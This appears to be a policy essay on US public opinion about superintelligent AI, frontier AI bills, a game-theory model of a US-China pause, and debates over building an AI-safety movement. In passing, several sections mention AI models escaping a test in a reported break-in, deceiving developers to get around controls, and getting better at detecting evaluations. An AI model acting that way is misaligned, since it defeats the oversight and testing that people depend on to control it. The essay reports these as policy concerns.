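In Bryson Gillette's survey on superintelligent AI, 61% of respondents expected humans to keep little or no control. They are the hardest audience for anyone who argues that safe AI is possible. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, but did not specify its goals, so respondents had to guess them.

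They could have had different reasons. Some probably think that nobody can control something so much smarter than people, which contradicts the usual case for safe AI. Others may think that scientists could learn to control it with enough time, but that companies in a race won't make the effort. An advocate of friendly AI can agree with the second group and propose a law that makes companies wait. Persuading the first group would require technical evidence that doesn't exist yet.

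The figure is even more awkward for people who want an AI that looks after humanity without taking orders, like Yudkowsky's 2004 design or Hinton's motherly machines. Humans would have little control over such an AI even if it worked perfectly, so its supporters can't call the 61% mistaken and would have to persuade people that losing control can be acceptable. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so this version of friendly AI might lose badly in a vote.

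Convincing people that control is possible could still reduce opposition to building superintelligence. Suppose that 75% of those who expect little control oppose it, along with 31% of everyone else. These two figures are invented, but they would produce the overall figure of 58%. If an advocate persuaded half of the pessimists that people would stay in control, and that half then opposed superintelligence at the 31% rate, overall opposition would fall to about 44%. Bryson Gillette could supply the real figures by publishing how the answers to its two questions overlap.

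### What each bill would accept as proof of safety

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced systems) by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much a company has to show first. The table adds three other proposals for comparison.

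| Proposal | Who would examine the AI | What would have to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The model meets federal safety standards before anyone uses it, even inside the company. |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent organizations | The model is safe enough for the government to approve its release. |
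| Revised FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Independent organizations | There is no binding federal safety standard to meet, but the government could block a dangerous model. |
| National AI Charter Act (Rep. Jayapal) | The government, in isolated testing facilities | High-risk systems are safe. |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Independent evaluators, whom the company may pay | The government has to show that a model poses an imminent risk of a specified kind. |
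| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A new agency, for AI below the level of superintelligence | No evidence would be enough to permit superintelligence. |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, limit how fast a company's AI becomes more capable and require human oversight of its research. The government could slow a company down without first proving that its next model was dangerous, which would help if nobody can tell in time whether it is.

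None of the three bills defines safety in a way that would settle whether a superintelligence was friendly. Regulators would write the standards later and have to rely largely on tests, which more capable models are getting better at detecting. None of the bills would require that the two conditions of the October 2025 statement be met.

The Hugging Face break-in shows the value of letting evaluators examine models before a company uses them internally. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. But it covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.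 The bill might therefore not apply to the kind of event that prompted it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a similar gap. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a model deceiving its developer to get around controls would count as a "critical safety incident" only if it happened outside a designed evaluation. Companies need to be able to run alarming tests without reporting each one, but an AI that escapes from a test is also acting outside it.

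Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would need a judge's order, and no other agency could suspend the model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that these requirements might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. In June, for example, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading companies had done, though weaker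 than the FRONTIER Act.

Jayapal's framework goes furthest in giving the public a continuing say. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress and reapproval every ten years, and their boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the framework does not define "AI company."

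### Why none of them has passed

The simplest reason is that the strongest bills were new. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in December, and Schiff's bill was only days old. But Congress had been working on AI all year, and older bills had stalled too.

In June, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which was waiting for a hearing in another committee. Speaker Mike Johnson warned against rushing, and the House then left for the midterm campaign.

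The most divisive part of the June draft was a proposed three-year override of state laws on how companies build AI. Companies generally prefer one national rule to fifty different ones, while safety advocates fear that a weak national rule would replace stronger state ones. In November Trahan proposed to override only the weaker state laws. Obernolte, a Republican who led the original bill with her, has not signed on to the new version. Neither of the other two main bills would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

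Political groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 races by the time of the survey in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. This spending may have begun to backfire, since about three-quarters of the voters surveyed said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from such groups.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to hold hearings and pass a bill through the House, but Trump could veto it. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge, and some incoming committee leaders have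 lobbied against a special AI panel that would take over part of their work.

It is unclear how much pressure voters will apply. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of respondents said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but hardly any had named AI as a top issue in Jain's earlier figures. People may care about a subject when a pollster mentions it and still vote mainly on prices or health care. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years and wasn't sure that everyone in Congress had.

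Even if a bill passes, it may take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028, but the danger that Amodei described in September was six to twelve months away.

### When stopping is in each country's interest

Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that China would gain an advantage. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two rival countries would each prefer to pause out of self-interest. They use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide.

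In their model, each country either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner's AI gets out of control, both countries lose *C*. The chance that a winner's AI is safe is *s*, which is 0.85 for a country that raced and 1 for a country that paused. A country's expected payoff, with *s*′ as the rival's safety, is:

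chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*]

Suppose the two countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both do the same thing. With the setting Roussel and colleagues use for well-informed rivals, a country that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time. The table gives one country's payoff for three values of *C*.

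| What the countries do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 0.28 when they could have had 0.50 by both pausing. When *C* is 3, a country does best by copying its rival. If the rival pauses, for example, pausing earns 0.50 and racing only 0.33. The country should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 48% likely to do so, which makes inspections and other ways of building trust very valuable. When *C* is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. Copying the rival is best when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9.

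A value of 1.6 means that losing control would be only 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Most people would consider human extinction much worse than that. Governments that keep racing may therefore distrust their rivals or doubt that the risk is anywhere near 15%.

That doubt changes the result greatly. If a government thinks racing adds a 1% risk and gives the same gain in speed, it will match a rival's pause only if *C* is at least about 38. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of losing control as the crucial variable, but Trump was disputing the danger's probability when he called it a hoax. Campaigners who want a moratorium probably have to convince governments that a disaster is likely, since almost everyone agrees that it would be bad.

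Another problem arises if one country is ahead. Suppose it would win 88% of the time if both did the same thing. At *C* = 3, the leader should pause even if its rival races, but the rival should race, because rushing is its best chance of catching up. The rival would match the leader's pause only if *C* were above about 3.6. Persuading the American public would not be enough in that case.

The model also assumes that friendly AI is possible. A country that pauses can still win, and its AI is then perfectly safe, so "pause" means taking as long as safety requires. If extra time did nothing to reduce the risk, pausing would only slow the country down. A permanent ban, like the one Sanders and Casar propose, would have to be modeled as a different game.

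Promises about friendly AI could change the payoffs in either direction. *C* is measured relative to the value of winning safely, so a government that comes to expect enormous benefits from superintelligence will see a disaster as relatively less bad and be more willing to race. But if it also expects the winner to share those benefits, it will fear losing less. Lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the first threshold, from about 1.6 to 0.8.

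Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite expert statements, polls and the safety institutes that several countries began creating in 2023. Much of this evidence is American or British, but a moratorium would need China's participation too. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Anthony Aguirre, are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, though anyone can check the paper's algebra. The model also treats each country as a single rational player, but the United States does not behave like one because Trump and Congress disagree about the danger.

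### The argument over a broad coalition

If public opinion has to overcome a veto or bring about a treaty, the movement needs many more people. Transformer argued in the spring of 2026 that safety advocates should have looked for them years earlier. The advocates had mostly tried to persuade researchers, officials and donors, which left ordinary people's anger about AI to industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said Congress would act on AI one way or another, and whichever groups organized would shape the law.

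A protest against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By comparison, voters in November approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centers or related construction, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. McCoy argues that people turn out for things already affecting them. The ballot measures also gave voters some control over data centers, whereas a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) said that people relate to the *Terminator* films but that he could do nothing to control AI.

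But the data center votes were not about superintelligence. In a survey of 1,000 adults in August, 65% opposed data centers in their own communities. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. Someone who joined the movement over water or noise might be satisfied if the company built its data center elsewhere. A friendly AI would probably need data centers too, so banning them could also block the research that the case for friendly AI requires.

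Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks that safety advocates' best assets are their experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also expects that a campaign that takes up everyone's complaints about AI will drop the risk of extinction, because other demands are easier to rally people around. The legislation so far doesn't support this prediction, since the three main bills of December are all about the most advanced models, even though data centers dominated the election. Jayapal's framework is closer to what Leicht fears, because it combines safety tests with union bargaining and rules on which businesses an AI company may own.

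Another worry is that AI will become a partisan issue. The gap between the parties varies with the question:

- On the Sanders and Casar proposal, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans were in favor.
- On a pause, Politico found support from 58% of people who had voted for the Democratic candidate in 2024 and 44% of those who had voted for Trump.
- On the pace of AI, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was too fast.
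- On local data centers, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were opposed.

The polls are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that superintelligence divides the parties less than data centers do, which is a reason to be careful about merging the two causes. In the August survey, people who opposed data centers were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, so Democratic politicians have good reason to adopt the issue. An international treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and neither party holds that many seats.

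Violence is a more immediate danger. On April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' names and addresses. He had written online about the danger AI poses to humanity and posted 34 messages in a public chat group run by PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people on social media cheered it.

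One objection to mass outreach is that someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may feel justified in attacking it. Campaigners sometimes make this worse. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, within weeks of hiring him, after clips surfaced of him talking about people burning down the AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language. Transformer argues that political organizing gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism have produced little violence against oil executives. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, but most climate activists don't expect one company to kill everyone within a few years. A single arrest is too little evidence to tell whether outreach provokes more violence than it prevents.

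In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign was modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in 1982, and polls found that roughly 70% of Americans supported a freeze, close to the 68% for the Sanders and Casar proposal. President Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984. The freeze never happened, but in 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that scrapped an entire class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the movement contributed to the treaty.
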